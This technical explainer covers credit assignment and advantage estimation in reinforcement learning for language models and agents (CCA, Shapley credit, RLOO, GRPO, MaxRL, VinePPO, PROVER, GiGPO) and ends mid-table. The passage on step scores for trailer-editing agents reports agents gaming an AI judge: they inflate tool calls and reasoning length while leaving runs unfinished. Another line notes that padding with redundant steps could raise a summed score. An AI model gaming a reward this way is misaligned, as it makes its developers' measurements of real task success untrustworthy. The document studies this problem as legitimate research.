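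The theorem covers the advantage estimate but not the update, which also depends on the gradient of the log-probability. Suppose an agent picks one action 90% of the time and earns a reward of +1 or −1 from it, depending on a coin toss. The other action always earns 0. Including the coin's result in the baseline reduces the average squared advantage from 0.9 to 0.09. But the variance of the update rises from 0.009 to 0.066, because the baseline adds the coin's noise to the rare action, which has the larger gradient.

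To find a suitable Φ, CCA minimizes four quantities together:

- (G − V(s, Φ))², which makes Φ informative about the return.
- −log h(a | s, Φ), which trains a separate predictor h to work out the action from Φ.
- The Kullback–Leibler divergence between π(a | s) and h(a | s, Φ), a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Reducing it changes Φ until the predictor can do no better than the policy's own probabilities.
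- −(G − V(s, Φ)) log π(a | s), the usual policy gradient term.

The second and third work against each other. Only the second changes the predictor. If the third changed it too, the predictor would become useless and miss any information about the action in Φ. A weak predictor can also miss this information.

### Interventional and counterfactual questions

We can ask either an interventional or a counterfactual question about an action the agent didn't take. The interventional question is what would happen if the agent left the key, and the answer is an average return of 55. The counterfactual question is about a particular run. If the agent took the key in a run where the apples were worth 10, leaving it in that same run would have given a return of 100. We can use an action value Q(s, a) to answer only the interventional question, because it averages over all chance outcomes.

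Causal theory answers the second with a structural causal model, which treats the outcome as a fixed function of the action and some random inputs. The calculation has three steps:

1. Abduction infers the random inputs from what happened. In this run, the apples were worth 10.
2. Intervention changes the action and leaves the random inputs alone.
3. Prediction works out the new result, which is 100.

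The first step requires knowing how chance enters the result, and data may not settle this. Mesnard and colleagues use an example from Judea Pearl in which a player guesses the result of a fair coin toss. In one model, the player wins if the guess matches the coin. In the other, the player wins on heads, whatever the guess. Each guess wins half the time in both models, so records of guesses and wins look the same. But a different guess would always have reversed the result in the first model and never in the second.

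CCA avoids building such a model by using only information, Φ, that is independent of the action. Mesnard and colleagues prove that the counterfactual return given Φ is then Q(s, a, Φ), which an algorithm can learn from ordinary runs. The proof assumes that the independence reflects the causal structure and isn't a numerical coincidence. Q(s, a, Φ) still averages over anything Φ doesn't capture, which could include the price of the apples.

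A learner can reach the right policy with a wrong counterfactual model. Mesnard and colleagues describe a drug that raises the recovery rate from one third to two thirds. It might help a third of patients and harm nobody, or it might help two thirds and harm the rest. The average benefit is 1/3 in both cases, so the doctor should prescribe it. In the first model, the estimated benefit for a treated patient is 1/2 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise, with a variance of 0.06. In the second, the estimates are +1 and −1, with a variance of 0.89. A learner that used the first model would therefore need far fewer patients to reach the same decision, even if the second model were true.

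### How well CCA works

Mesnard and colleagues first tested CCA on a one-step task. The agent sees a number between −10 and 10 and has to choose the same number. Its reward is the negative squared error plus random noise. Afterwards, it receives a list of numbers that mixes information about the target, its choice and the noise. As the noise increased, the ordinary policy gradient performed much worse, while CCA's performance hardly changed.

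However, CCA did worse with very little noise than with more. Its Φ still contained some information about the action, so the baseline counted part of the agent's own success as luck. Giving the independence term less weight reduced performance sharply.

In the high-variance Key-to-Door, the full version with rooms to walk through, CCA learned to open the door quickly and consistently. A standard actor-critic needed about 3 billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening it. Φ depended mostly on the steps just after the agent picked up an apple, when the apple's reward becomes visible, and hardly at all on the door.

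When every apple was worth 1, both the standard actor-critic and CCA solved the task perfectly. Both versions of HCA did worse than CCA in the high-variance task and had trouble even collecting apples in the low-variance one. The comparison was not quite even, because CCA's action predictor started from the current policy's probabilities and the HCA networks did not. A similar remedy had helped HCA in Schubert's tests.

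The last test combined up to six small tasks in one run. In each, the agent chose between two coloured boxes and got the reward in another room, after working on other tasks. Rewards for a correct choice ranged from 2 to 100. CCA learned all the tasks in under 500 million steps. After 2 billion steps, the actor-critic had learned only the two tasks with rewards of 80 and 100. Those rewards were noise when learning the other tasks.

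### Sharing credit among actions

Comparing one action at a time can give out too much credit. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 only if it takes the key and later turns it in the door's lock. Changing either action would lose the whole reward, so each gets a credit of 1, for a total of 2.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a group of players, solves this by averaging over every order in which the agent's choices can be replaced, one by one, with default ones. Each choice gets credit for the average change in the result when it is replaced. Here, the first replacement loses the reward and the second loses nothing more. Each choice comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5.

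Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, apply this to a run of T actions. Let Y_Z be the return of a replay in which default choices replace the actions in a set Z. The credit for action t is

cₜ = Σ [|Z|! (T − |Z| − 1)! / T!] (Y_Z − Y_{Z+t}), summed over every set Z that leaves out t

where |Z| is the number of actions in Z, and Z+t is the same set with action t added. A run of 100 actions has about 10³⁰ such sets, so the algorithm samples a few at random, often just one per run, and uses each replay to update the credit of every action.

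The credit each step gets depends heavily on the default. In a small grid world where the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, Li and colleagues calculated the credits for a perfect run of 13 steps. With random actions as the default, almost every step got similar credit. With a default that walked towards the goal but ignored walls, the steps after the door got almost none, since the default would have taken them too. During training, the default is the current policy.

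Li and colleagues set out four criteria for causal credit:

- **Admissibility:** an action that has no effect on the outcome gets no credit.
- **Power:** an action that does affect it gets some.
- **Normality:** for equal effects, an action gets more credit if the alternative that it improved on was more likely.
- **Effect scaling:** with the same default, a larger effect earns more credit.

They argue that their credits meet all four, but their proof of the second doesn't account for gains and losses that cancel. Suppose a run of two actions returns 1. Replacing only the first action gives 0, replacing only the second gives 1, and replacing both gives 2. The first action therefore raises the return by 1 if the second is kept and lowers it by 1 if the second is replaced, so its credit is zero even though it affects the return in both cases.

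The paper's main theorem is that training on these credits leaves the best policy unchanged. The credits in a run add up to the run's return minus the return of a replay with every action replaced. The replay's return doesn't depend on the actions the agent chose, so it is a valid baseline. Multiplying each action's log-probability gradient by the total credit therefore gives the correct update on average.

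The paper's formula, however, multiplies each gradient by that action's own credit, which the proof doesn't cover. In the key-and-lock example, suppose the agent takes the key half the time. When a replay redraws that choice, the agent often reaches the door without the key, so the replay provides no information about the value of turning it. The average update for turning the key is then only 75% of the correct size. It still has the right sign, so the best policy in this example is the same.

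### What the replays assume

The method needs a simulator that can restart from the same state. A replay reuses the recorded actions, states and rewards while it matches the original run. Once it diverges, it draws new random events, and it goes back to the recorded ones only if it returns to a recorded state. Li and colleagues justify this by assuming that chance events in different states are independent. They point out that any environment can be modelled this way without changing its best policy. But as the coin game shows, two models can have the same best policy and still give different counterfactuals.

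In Key-to-Door, whether a replay without the key removes the luck depends on when the game sets the value of the apples. If the starting state includes the value, it is the same in the replay, and the returns differ by exactly 1. If the game draws the value when the agent enters the apple room, it draws a new one in the replay, because leaving the key has already changed the state. The difference can then be −89, 1 or 91, which is still right on average but again includes luck from the apples.

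Li and colleagues built the credits into a version of PPO and compared it with ordinary PPO, REINFORCE and eight earlier credit assignment methods, including HCA, CCA, COCOA and RUDDER. In their main test, the first of about 100 actions leads to one of two branches. The last action decides the reward on one branch, and a coin toss decides it on the other. Several of the older methods did as well as the new one or better without extra noise, but the new method did best when every reward had added noise with a standard deviation of 3.

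In another task, only the first of 100 actions mattered, and the noise had a standard deviation of 10. The new method succeeded in all its runs, REINFORCE in about 58% and PPO in about 5%. The new method needed a quarter as many episodes as PPO but about half as many simulated steps, because each of its episodes included a replay.

The third task was a combination lock of up to 25 steps, where a wrong action ended the run with a small reward. All the methods began with a recording of one successful run. Only the new method worked reliably beyond ten steps, and only when it also replayed past runs with large credits more often. It used 16 replays per run, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it had no advantage once all simulation was counted.

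These tasks all have few possible states and actions, and Li and colleagues leave Atari games and simulated robots for future work. None of the ten comparison methods restarts the simulator to try a different action. Adding a simpler method that does, such as one that averages a few fresh continuations after each alternative action, would show how much of the improvement comes from the Shapley formula and how much from restarting the simulator.

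## Group baselines in training language models

Replaying a run from a chosen point usually requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state. With a language model, returning to the start is easy because the starting state is the prompt. The model can answer the same prompt many times, and the average reward of those answers estimates the prompt's value, V. The answers can therefore serve as baselines for one another, so the training algorithm doesn't need a critic.

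### Leave-one-out REINFORCE

Let r₁ to r_G be the rewards for G answers to one prompt. Leave-one-out REINFORCE, or RLOO, scores each answer against the average of the others:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (G − 1)

The update is this score times the gradient of the answer's log-probability. The model samples each answer independently, so the baseline for answer i doesn't depend on answer i, and subtracting it doesn't change the average update.

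Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, trained a network this way to find short routes through 20 cities. The network needed less data to reach the same performance when they sampled several routes for each map instead of one. In their slides for a later paper, *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Distributions by Sampling Without Replacement* (2020), they credit the formula to Mnih and Rezende, who published it in 2016.

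A small group gives a noisy baseline. If the rewards for a prompt have variance σ², the average squared score in a group of G answers is σ²(1 + 1/(G − 1)). Using the prompt's exact value as the baseline would give σ², so the average is twice as large with two answers and 14% larger with eight.

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied the method to language models trained on human preferences. The standard algorithm at the time was PPO, which can require four models in memory: the policy, a frozen reference copy, the reward model and the critic. Ahmadian and colleagues argued that the critic was meant to reduce erratic gradients, which are hardly a problem for these models. A pretrained model puts most of its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step, so its gradients are less erratic than those of a policy that starts from random parameters. When they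 raised λ in PPO from 0 to 1, the reward improved with each increase. At λ = 1, the critic is only a baseline and its predictions no longer replace any of the return.

They also treated a whole answer as a single action, because the reward model scores only complete answers. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's answer to a reference answer.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
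|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Critic as baseline only, no clipping | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE, running average as baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, 2 answers | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, 4 answers | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

The gap in the last column probably overstates PPO's disadvantage. PPO's answers in that test averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four answers, which suggests that the PPO run had a problem that better settings might have fixed.

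### GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek later used for DeepSeek-R1. It subtracts the average reward of the whole group, r̄, and divides by the group's standard deviation, σ_r:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ_r

Every token in the answer gets this number as its advantage in PPO's clipped objective. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark.

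If a model gives eight answers and two are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Method | Each correct answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the group mean | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| RLOO | +0.86 | −0.29 |
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 |

In every row, the score for a correct answer is three times as large as the score for a wrong one, with the opposite sign. So for a single question, the three methods differ only in scale. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts relative to the others.

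GRPO includes each answer in its own baseline, which Williams had ruled out in 1992. With G answers, the damage is small. We can rewrite the score before division as

rᵢ − r̄ = (1 − 1/G) rᵢ − (1/G) × (sum of the other rewards)

The other rewards don't depend on answer i, so the last term averages to zero. The expected gradient therefore has the correct direction but is (1 − 1/G) times its proper size, which is 87.5% with eight answers and half with two. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that multiplying the score by G/(G − 1) gives RLOO, so raising the learning rate by the same factor makes up the difference.

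### Groups in which every answer gets the same reward

If all the answers in a group are correct, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, even though it still has to generate all the answers. With groups of eight, this happens to fewer than 1% of groups at a pass rate of 50%, 43% at a pass rate of 10% or 90%, and 92% at a pass rate of 1%.

DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, keeps only the groups with at least one correct and one wrong answer, as *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes. Training then focuses on questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

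A second reward can make these groups harmful. *EFRame* (2025) warns that when all the answers are right or all are wrong, a bonus for something else, such as brevity, determines all the scores. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse. Suppose all eight answers are wrong and one earns a bonus of 0.01 for being short. The standard deviation is also tiny, so that answer scores +2.65, the same as if it were the only correct answer. For this reason, *EFRame* uses only right-or-wrong rewards where possible.

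### Should hard questions count for more?

Liu and colleagues call dividing by the standard deviation a bias, because it gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Their version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), omits this division. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* treats the dispute as a choice of how to weight each question by its pass rate p. Each method's update for a question is on average w(p)∇p, where ∇p is the direction that raises the pass rate. The weight w is 1 for ordinary reinforcement learning, 1/p for maximum likelihood, and 1/√(p(1 − p)) for GRPO.

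The formula for GRPO assumes a very large group. The effect is much milder with 16 answers, because a question with a 1% pass rate usually produces no correct answers. When a group does have one correct answer, its standard deviation is 0.24, well above the 0.10 that the formula uses.

| Pass rate | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, very large group | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 | 10 |
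| GRPO, 16 answers | 3.7 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| MaxRL, 16 answers | 14 | 7.9 | 2 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Maximum likelihood | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1.1 | 1 |

A developer may want extra weight on hard questions. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulates 6,000 questions with realistic pass rates and groups of eight answers. Questions with pass rates below 10% or above 90% accounted for 17% of GRPO's total update. After 150 steps of GRPO, the hardest quarter of the questions had an average pass rate of 99%, and hard questions improved faster than under Dr. GRPO. But each simulated question has its own single parameter, so the simulation leaves out the interference between questions that can occur in a real network.

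GRPO gives easy questions the same extra weight as hard ones, but the extra weight on easy questions is harder to defend. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* suggests that it may be one reason GRPO makes a model's answers less varied.

Dividing by a group's standard deviation can go badly wrong when rewards can take any value, because the standard deviation can be almost zero. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared GRPO with and without this division on two simulated control tasks. The average scores differed by at most 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, except on one version of a pendulum task. There, group standard deviations near the top of the range came to be hundreds of times as large as those near the bottom, so the division gave great weight to groups that contained almost no information.

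### Dividing by length

GRPO's original objective also averages over the tokens in each answer, which divides an answer's score by its length. With the scores from the example, each token in a wrong answer of 500 tokens gets −0.58/500, and each token in a wrong answer of 5,000 tokens gets a tenth of that. The division therefore weakens the penalty for long wrong answers and favours short correct ones.

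PPO's formula doesn't divide by length either, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source versions they examined do, including some older than GRPO. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and dividing by it does no harm. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead.

They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with each method. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Under Dr. GRPO, length levelled off, wrong answers were much shorter, and accuracy was similar. Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, so this test can't show how much each one mattered, but the argument about length explains the result better. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports that argument with a different training method. Its outputs were longer when the model learned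 from both correct and wrong answers than when it learned only from correct ones.

This bias matters for interpreting DeepSeek's results, because many people took the growing length of the model's answers as a sign that it was learning to reason. Liu and colleagues compared the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained without any examples of reasoning, with those of the model it started from. Wrong answers had grown from about 1,040 characters to 8,210 and correct answers from 620 to 4,970, both about eightfold. The division by length should have made correct answers shorter, so the bias is unlikely to explain all of the growth.

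DAPO's remedy is to add up the contributions of all the tokens in a group and divide by the number of tokens, so each token counts equally whether its answer is long or short.

### A baseline for maximum likelihood

The usual argument for baselines does not apply to MaxRL because MaxRL divides by the number of correct answers, K. Subtracting a baseline b would subtract b/K times each answer's gradient from the update. K is one higher if that answer is correct, so this term no longer averages to zero.

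MaxRL instead subtracts something that is sure to average to zero, the plain average of all N log-probability gradients, Sᵢ. The update becomes

Σᵢ (rᵢ/K − 1/N) Sᵢ

With two correct answers out of eight, a correct answer gets 1/2 − 1/8 = 0.375 and a wrong one gets −0.125. Multiplying by eight to match the earlier table gives +3 and −1, the same values as subtracting the group mean from each reward and dividing the result by that mean. In code, the only change from GRPO's score is to divide by the mean instead of the standard deviation.

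If no answer is correct, the formula would still push down all eight. The researchers skip the update in that case, which they found simpler and more effective. This changes the objective slightly. A group of N answers then gives the weight

w(p) = (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹) / p

instead of the same expression with N as the exponent. The weights for MaxRL in the table include this change.

MaxRL's advantage over the other methods was largest on small models with plenty of data. The researchers trained a 3-million-parameter network to find paths through a million mazes. RLOO with 128 attempts per maze did worse than MaxRL with 4, and GRPO with 128 did worse than MaxRL with 16. On a fixed set of GSM8K problems, with a 360-million-parameter model, RLOO and GRPO peaked after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL learned more slowly at first, overtook them at about 30 passes and was still improving at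 50.

With larger models, MaxRL and GRPO differed mainly in the variety of answers they produced. A common measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. Training with GRPO often raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k for large k, because the model stops trying unusual approaches. The researchers trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and tested each on four sets of mathematics problems. In seven of the eight comparisons, MaxRL had a higher pass@k than both GRPO and the untrained model. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, MaxRL matched GRPO's results with 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts. MaxRL works only with right-or-wrong rewards, and the researchers leave its use for runs of many turns to future work.

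### The same credit for every token

RLOO, GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL all compare whole answers. If an answer is correct, every token in it gets the same credit, including false starts and filler. Zhang points out that if an agent makes one bad tool call on its third turn and fails, the dozens of good actions that follow get the same penalty as the bad call.

In *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) derive GRPO as REINFORCE with a group average as its baseline and call its uniform credit a failure of credit assignment. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and found that the gradients from the answers in a group lay mostly along about two directions, whether the group had two, four or eight answers. Although the extra answers added few new directions, the model learned faster with larger groups.

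Mishra and colleagues also argue that GRPO becomes biased over several turns, because it compares the total reward with the value of the first state rather than the current one. This causes an error in the estimated advantage but doesn't bias the gradient. Neither the rewards already received nor the value of any earlier state depends on the agent's current action, so both average out of the update. They do add noise, which can grow with the number of turns.

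Uniform credit is correct on average for the same reason. A filler token appears in both correct and wrong answers, so the updates that raise and lower its probability cancel over enough groups. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) offers a more ambitious explanation of why GRPO works on long answers, arguing that backpropagation through the model already carries a signal similar to the gradient of a value function. The derivation treats text as continuous, although tokens are discrete.

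### The return of the critic

A critic can give different tokens different credit, but after DeepSeek-R1 most open-source projects stopped using one. According to Wei and colleagues, developers wanted to save memory and keep their code simple, and they didn't trust the critic's predictions. The critic is usually another language model of similar size, and it has to predict partway through a long piece of reasoning whether the final answer will be right.

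Yuan and colleagues got PPO to work on long chains of reasoning with VC-PPO, which sets λ to 1 only for the critic. The policy can still use a lower λ to reduce noise.

VAPO, a later method that Wei and colleagues describe, also adjusts the policy's λ to the length H of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(αH)

Under this rule, the weight of the full return at the first token stays close to e^(−1/α) however long the answer is, instead of fading towards zero. That value is 14% for α = 0.5 and 51% for α = 1.5. A smaller α means relying more on the critic.

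Other work tries to improve the critic. The critic in *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) writes out its reasoning before it predicts a value. Some critics get information that the policy doesn't have, such as the reference answer or the hidden tests for a coding task. Given the state, this information doesn't depend on what the agent does next, so a baseline can use it. A hindsight baseline can use the price of the apples for the same reason.

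### Critics and groups compared

The number of runs per update matters a great deal, but most earlier comparisons tested only one value. Wei and colleagues varied it across more than 1,200 training runs, comparing methods that used the same policy objective and differed only in how they estimated the advantage. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and a 4-billion-parameter agent on computer terminal tasks of up to 64 turns each. The table shows average test scores in percent.

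| Task and runs per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics, 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal, 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal, 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal, 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

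PPO did better than GRPO when each update used few runs. When each update used many, GRPO caught up with the PPO versions that relied lightly on the critic and overtook the one that relied on it heavily. The mathematics scores are averages over three training runs, but each terminal score comes from one training run.

GRPO is at a disadvantage partly because it repeats each task to form a group, so the same number of runs covers fewer tasks. With 128 terminal runs, GRPO tries 8 tasks 16 times each, while PPO can try 128 different tasks once each. PPO's critics in these experiments were also given the reference solutions or grading tests, which a developer may not always have.

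Wei and colleagues explain the pattern with two numbers for each method. The first, c, is the cosine of the angle between the method's average update and the true gradient, so c = 1 means the direction is right on average. The second, ν, measures the noise of a single run relative to the size of the average update. With B runs per update, the expected cosine is about

c / √(1 + ν/B)

More runs reduce the effect of ν but can't raise the cosine above c. For example, suppose GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 3,000, and PPO has c = 0.9 and ν = 1,000. With 100 runs, the cosines are 0.18 for GRPO and 0.27 for PPO, so PPO's updates point closer to the right direction. With 10,000 runs, they are 0.88 for GRPO and 0.86 for PPO. The cosines are equal at about 7,500 runs.

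Longer tasks raise the noise. On a simulated running robot, GRPO's ν rose from 144 with 5 steps per run to 4,032 with 200. On the pendulum task, GRPO needed 4 runs per update to overtake the version of PPO that relied heavily on its critic when each run had 5 steps, 256 when it had 25, and 65,536 when it had 200. On both tasks, PPO did almost equally well when it used the critic only as a baseline, so bootstrapping wasn't the source of its advantage.

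The critic also takes computing time. In the terminal tasks, PPO with α = 0.5 and 128 runs per update slightly outscored GRPO with 512, and used an estimated 91 hours of GPU time, compared with GRPO's 342. Training the critic in advance took about another 50 hours, so PPO still used less than half as much time in total. At 2,048 runs per update, however, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computing time.

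## Credit within long language-model trajectories

GRPO gives every token in a run the same score, based on a single result at the end. That score covers about 23,000 tokens on a hard competition problem, and about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens in the software-repair setup that Zhang cites. An agent that operates a desktop computer can use up to a million tokens.

The resulting errors include rewards for harmful turns in successful runs, which *ProCAP* (2026) describes. These errors cancel out over enough runs, but long runs are slow and expensive to produce. Researchers have therefore tried to learn more from each run by giving its steps different amounts of credit.

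### Restarting from the middle of a solution

To return to the middle of a written solution, a program only has to give the model the problem and the text up to that point. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, use this to replace PPO's critic with direct measurements. They divide each solution into reasoning steps. At the start of every step, the model writes K fresh continuations, and the share that reach the right answer is the estimated value V̂ at that point. Every token in the step from sₜ to sₜ₊₁ gets the advantage

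Âₜ = V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

For the last step, the solution's actual reward replaces V̂(sₜ₊₁).

The default K is 9. If three of the nine continuations from before a step are correct, and six of the nine from after it are, the step gets 6/9 − 3/9 = +0.33. If those shares were the true probabilities, the estimate would have a standard deviation of 0.22, so a single estimate is rough. The estimate is still unbiased for any K because it doesn't rely on a network's predictions.

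For a solution of ten equally long steps, VinePPO generates 90 continuations, about as much text as 50 full solutions. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on school and competition mathematics. Each training iteration took up to five times as long as with PPO for the smaller model and twice as long for the larger one, but VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the smaller model and two-thirds with the larger. It also reached higher final accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO on both test sets.

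The researchers then checked PPO's critic against averages of 256 continuations. The critic explained 70% to 90% of the variance in returns, which is usually taken as a sign that a critic is well trained. But when it was used to pick the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of training. A critic can explain much of the variance just by predicting lower returns for harder problems, which doesn't help it compare two steps in the same solution. The comparison predates VC-PPO, which trains the critic in advance, so a better critic might have narrowed the gap.

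Zhang puts a hard competition problem at 20 to 100 reasoning steps, which would take up to 900 continuations. For an agent, each continuation also means restoring files or web pages and running the tools again. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the cost by resampling around only one part of a run. Their method, PROVER, works on groups in which some runs succeeded but fewer than half:

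1. A language model compares a successful run with the failed ones and picks a segment of up to four turns that may have made the difference.
2. The algorithm restores the environment to its state just before the segment, and the agent finishes the task eight times from there. It does the same from just after the segment.
3. If the success rate is higher after the segment, the algorithm adds the difference to the GRPO score of every token in the segment.

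The language model therefore only chooses where to look, and real outcomes determine the size of the bonus. Jung and colleagues tested the method on household tasks in ALFWorld, shopping tasks in the simulated online shop WebShop, and questions that require searching. The table gives the average score across the three, in percent, for models of 2 and 4 billion parameters.

| Method | What varies the credit within a run | 2B | 4B |
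|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Nothing | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with extra runs | Nothing | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| SPO-chain | Resampling at fixed points | 50.5 | 60.6 |
| GiGPO | Comparing actions at repeated states | 55.5 | 59.9 |
| CriticSearch | A language model's verdict on each action | 54.3 | 62.3 |
| PROVER | Resampling around one chosen segment | 59.4 | 64.4 |

PROVER needed only 2% to 17% more generated text than GRPO. Its advantage over GRPO depended on how it chose segments. When the researchers picked segments at random and kept everything else the same, the larger model averaged 59.7%, no better than with GRPO.

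Keeping only the positive differences introduces a bias. Suppose a segment has no effect, and the agent succeeds half the time whether it continues from before or after the segment. With eight continuations from each point, the measured difference is positive 40% of the time, and the average bonus is about 0.1 when it should be zero. The paper's proof that the estimate is unbiased applies to the differences before this filtering. The scores also come from repeated tests of the trained models, so they don't show how much results would vary between training runs.

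### Scoring each step

A trained process reward model can score the steps of new solutions without any continuations. In early work by Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023), people judged the individual steps of solutions, and the models learned from their labels.

Math-Shepherd replaced those people with resampling. As Zhang describes it, a model continues the solution several times from each step, and the step counts as correct if enough continuations reach the right answer. If five of eight continuations succeed after step 3 and none succeed after step 4, step 4 is labelled wrong. This is essentially VinePPO's measurement, made in advance and used to train a network. The labels depend on the model that writes the continuations, because a strong model can recover from a wrong step, which is then labelled correct. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*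 (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) cites earlier evidence that networks trained on these labels generalize worse than those trained on judgements from people or AI models.

For agents, continuations use a lot of resources because the tools have to run again. AgentPRM, which Zhang also describes, scores turns with temporal-difference learning and reports needing one-eighth as many samples as labelling by continuation, but bootstrapping introduces bias.

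Training also needs a rule for combining the step scores. The standard rule sets the value of a state to the expected sum of the scores still to come. PURE, a method from 2025, replaces the sum with the minimum:

standard: V(sₜ) = E[rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T]

PURE: V(sₜ) = E[min(rₜ, rₜ₊₁, …, r_T)]

Suppose a process reward model gives scores between 0 and 1 to two solutions.

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
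|---|---|---|---|
| Short, no mistakes | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Longer, one bad step | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 3.7 | 0.1 |

The sum is higher for the solution with the mistake, and a model could raise it further by adding easy, redundant steps. Extra steps can't raise the minimum. Using the minimum suits proofs, where one false step invalidates the argument. It works less well when a model makes a mistake, notices it and corrects it, because the low score still limits the value of every earlier step.

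Zhao and colleagues tested step scores on agents that edit film trailers. The agents had to select shots, put them in order, choose where to cut, and, in a task called Fine Cut, add sound and transitions. An AI judge rated every turn three times, and the algorithm added the average rating rₜ to the usual GRPO score A:

Aₜ = A + w (rₜ − μₜ) / σₜ

Here μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the ratings at the same turn number across all attempts at the task, including the one being scored. The weight w stayed at 0.5 in one version, and in another it started at 0.5 and gradually fell to zero between the 20th and 30th of 50 updates. A different AI model helped judge the final results, which are scored from 0 to 1.

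| Training | Selecting shots | Choosing cuts | Fine Cut | All four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.821 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| Step scores, fixed weight | 0.482 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
| Step scores, fading weight | 0.804 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 |

With a fixed weight, the agents learned to do what the judge rated highly. They looked at more images, reasoned at greater length and made about three times as many tool calls as agents trained on outcomes alone. The judge's ratings kept rising, but 44% of the runs hit a limit before the agent had finished, compared with 0.3% for outcome-only training. Gradually reducing the weight kept most of the early benefit and cut the share of unfinished runs to 6%.

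Step scores helped most on Fine Cut, where runs averaged more than 60 turns under outcome-only training. On the three shorter tasks, outcome rewards did about as well as the fading scores, averaging 0.559 against 0.568. Zhao and colleagues suggest that giving every turn the same score works badly when a run mixes good and bad turns. In the untrained model's Fine Cut runs, the judge called 17% of turns helpful and 36% harmful. In the shot-selection runs, it called 55% helpful and 9% harmful, so a shared score was wrong about fewer turns.

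*ProCAP* proposes a different safeguard. Its turn scores average to zero under GRPO's token weights, so they shift credit between turns without changing the outcome rewards.

### Comparing actions from the same state

Attempts at the same task often pass through the same situation. Several shopping agents may reach the same page of search results, or one agent may return to it after a wrong turn. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use these coincidences in a method called GiGPO. After a group of runs has finished, the algorithm collects all the actions taken from each repeated state and compares the discounted returns that followed:

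A_step(aₜ) = (Rₜ − mean return from that state) / F

where Rₜ is the discounted return from step t and F is either the standard deviation of those returns or simply 1. The algorithm adds this step score to the GRPO score for the whole run.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the idea with two runs that reach the same results page. In one, the agent clicks on the wrong item, goes back, clicks on the right one and buys it. In the other, it clicks on "next page" and never finds the item. With a discount factor of 0.95, F = 1, and a reward of 1 for the purchase, the three clicks get these scores:

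| Click | Steps until the reward | Return | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right item | 1 | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Wrong item | 3 | 0.86 | +0.25 |
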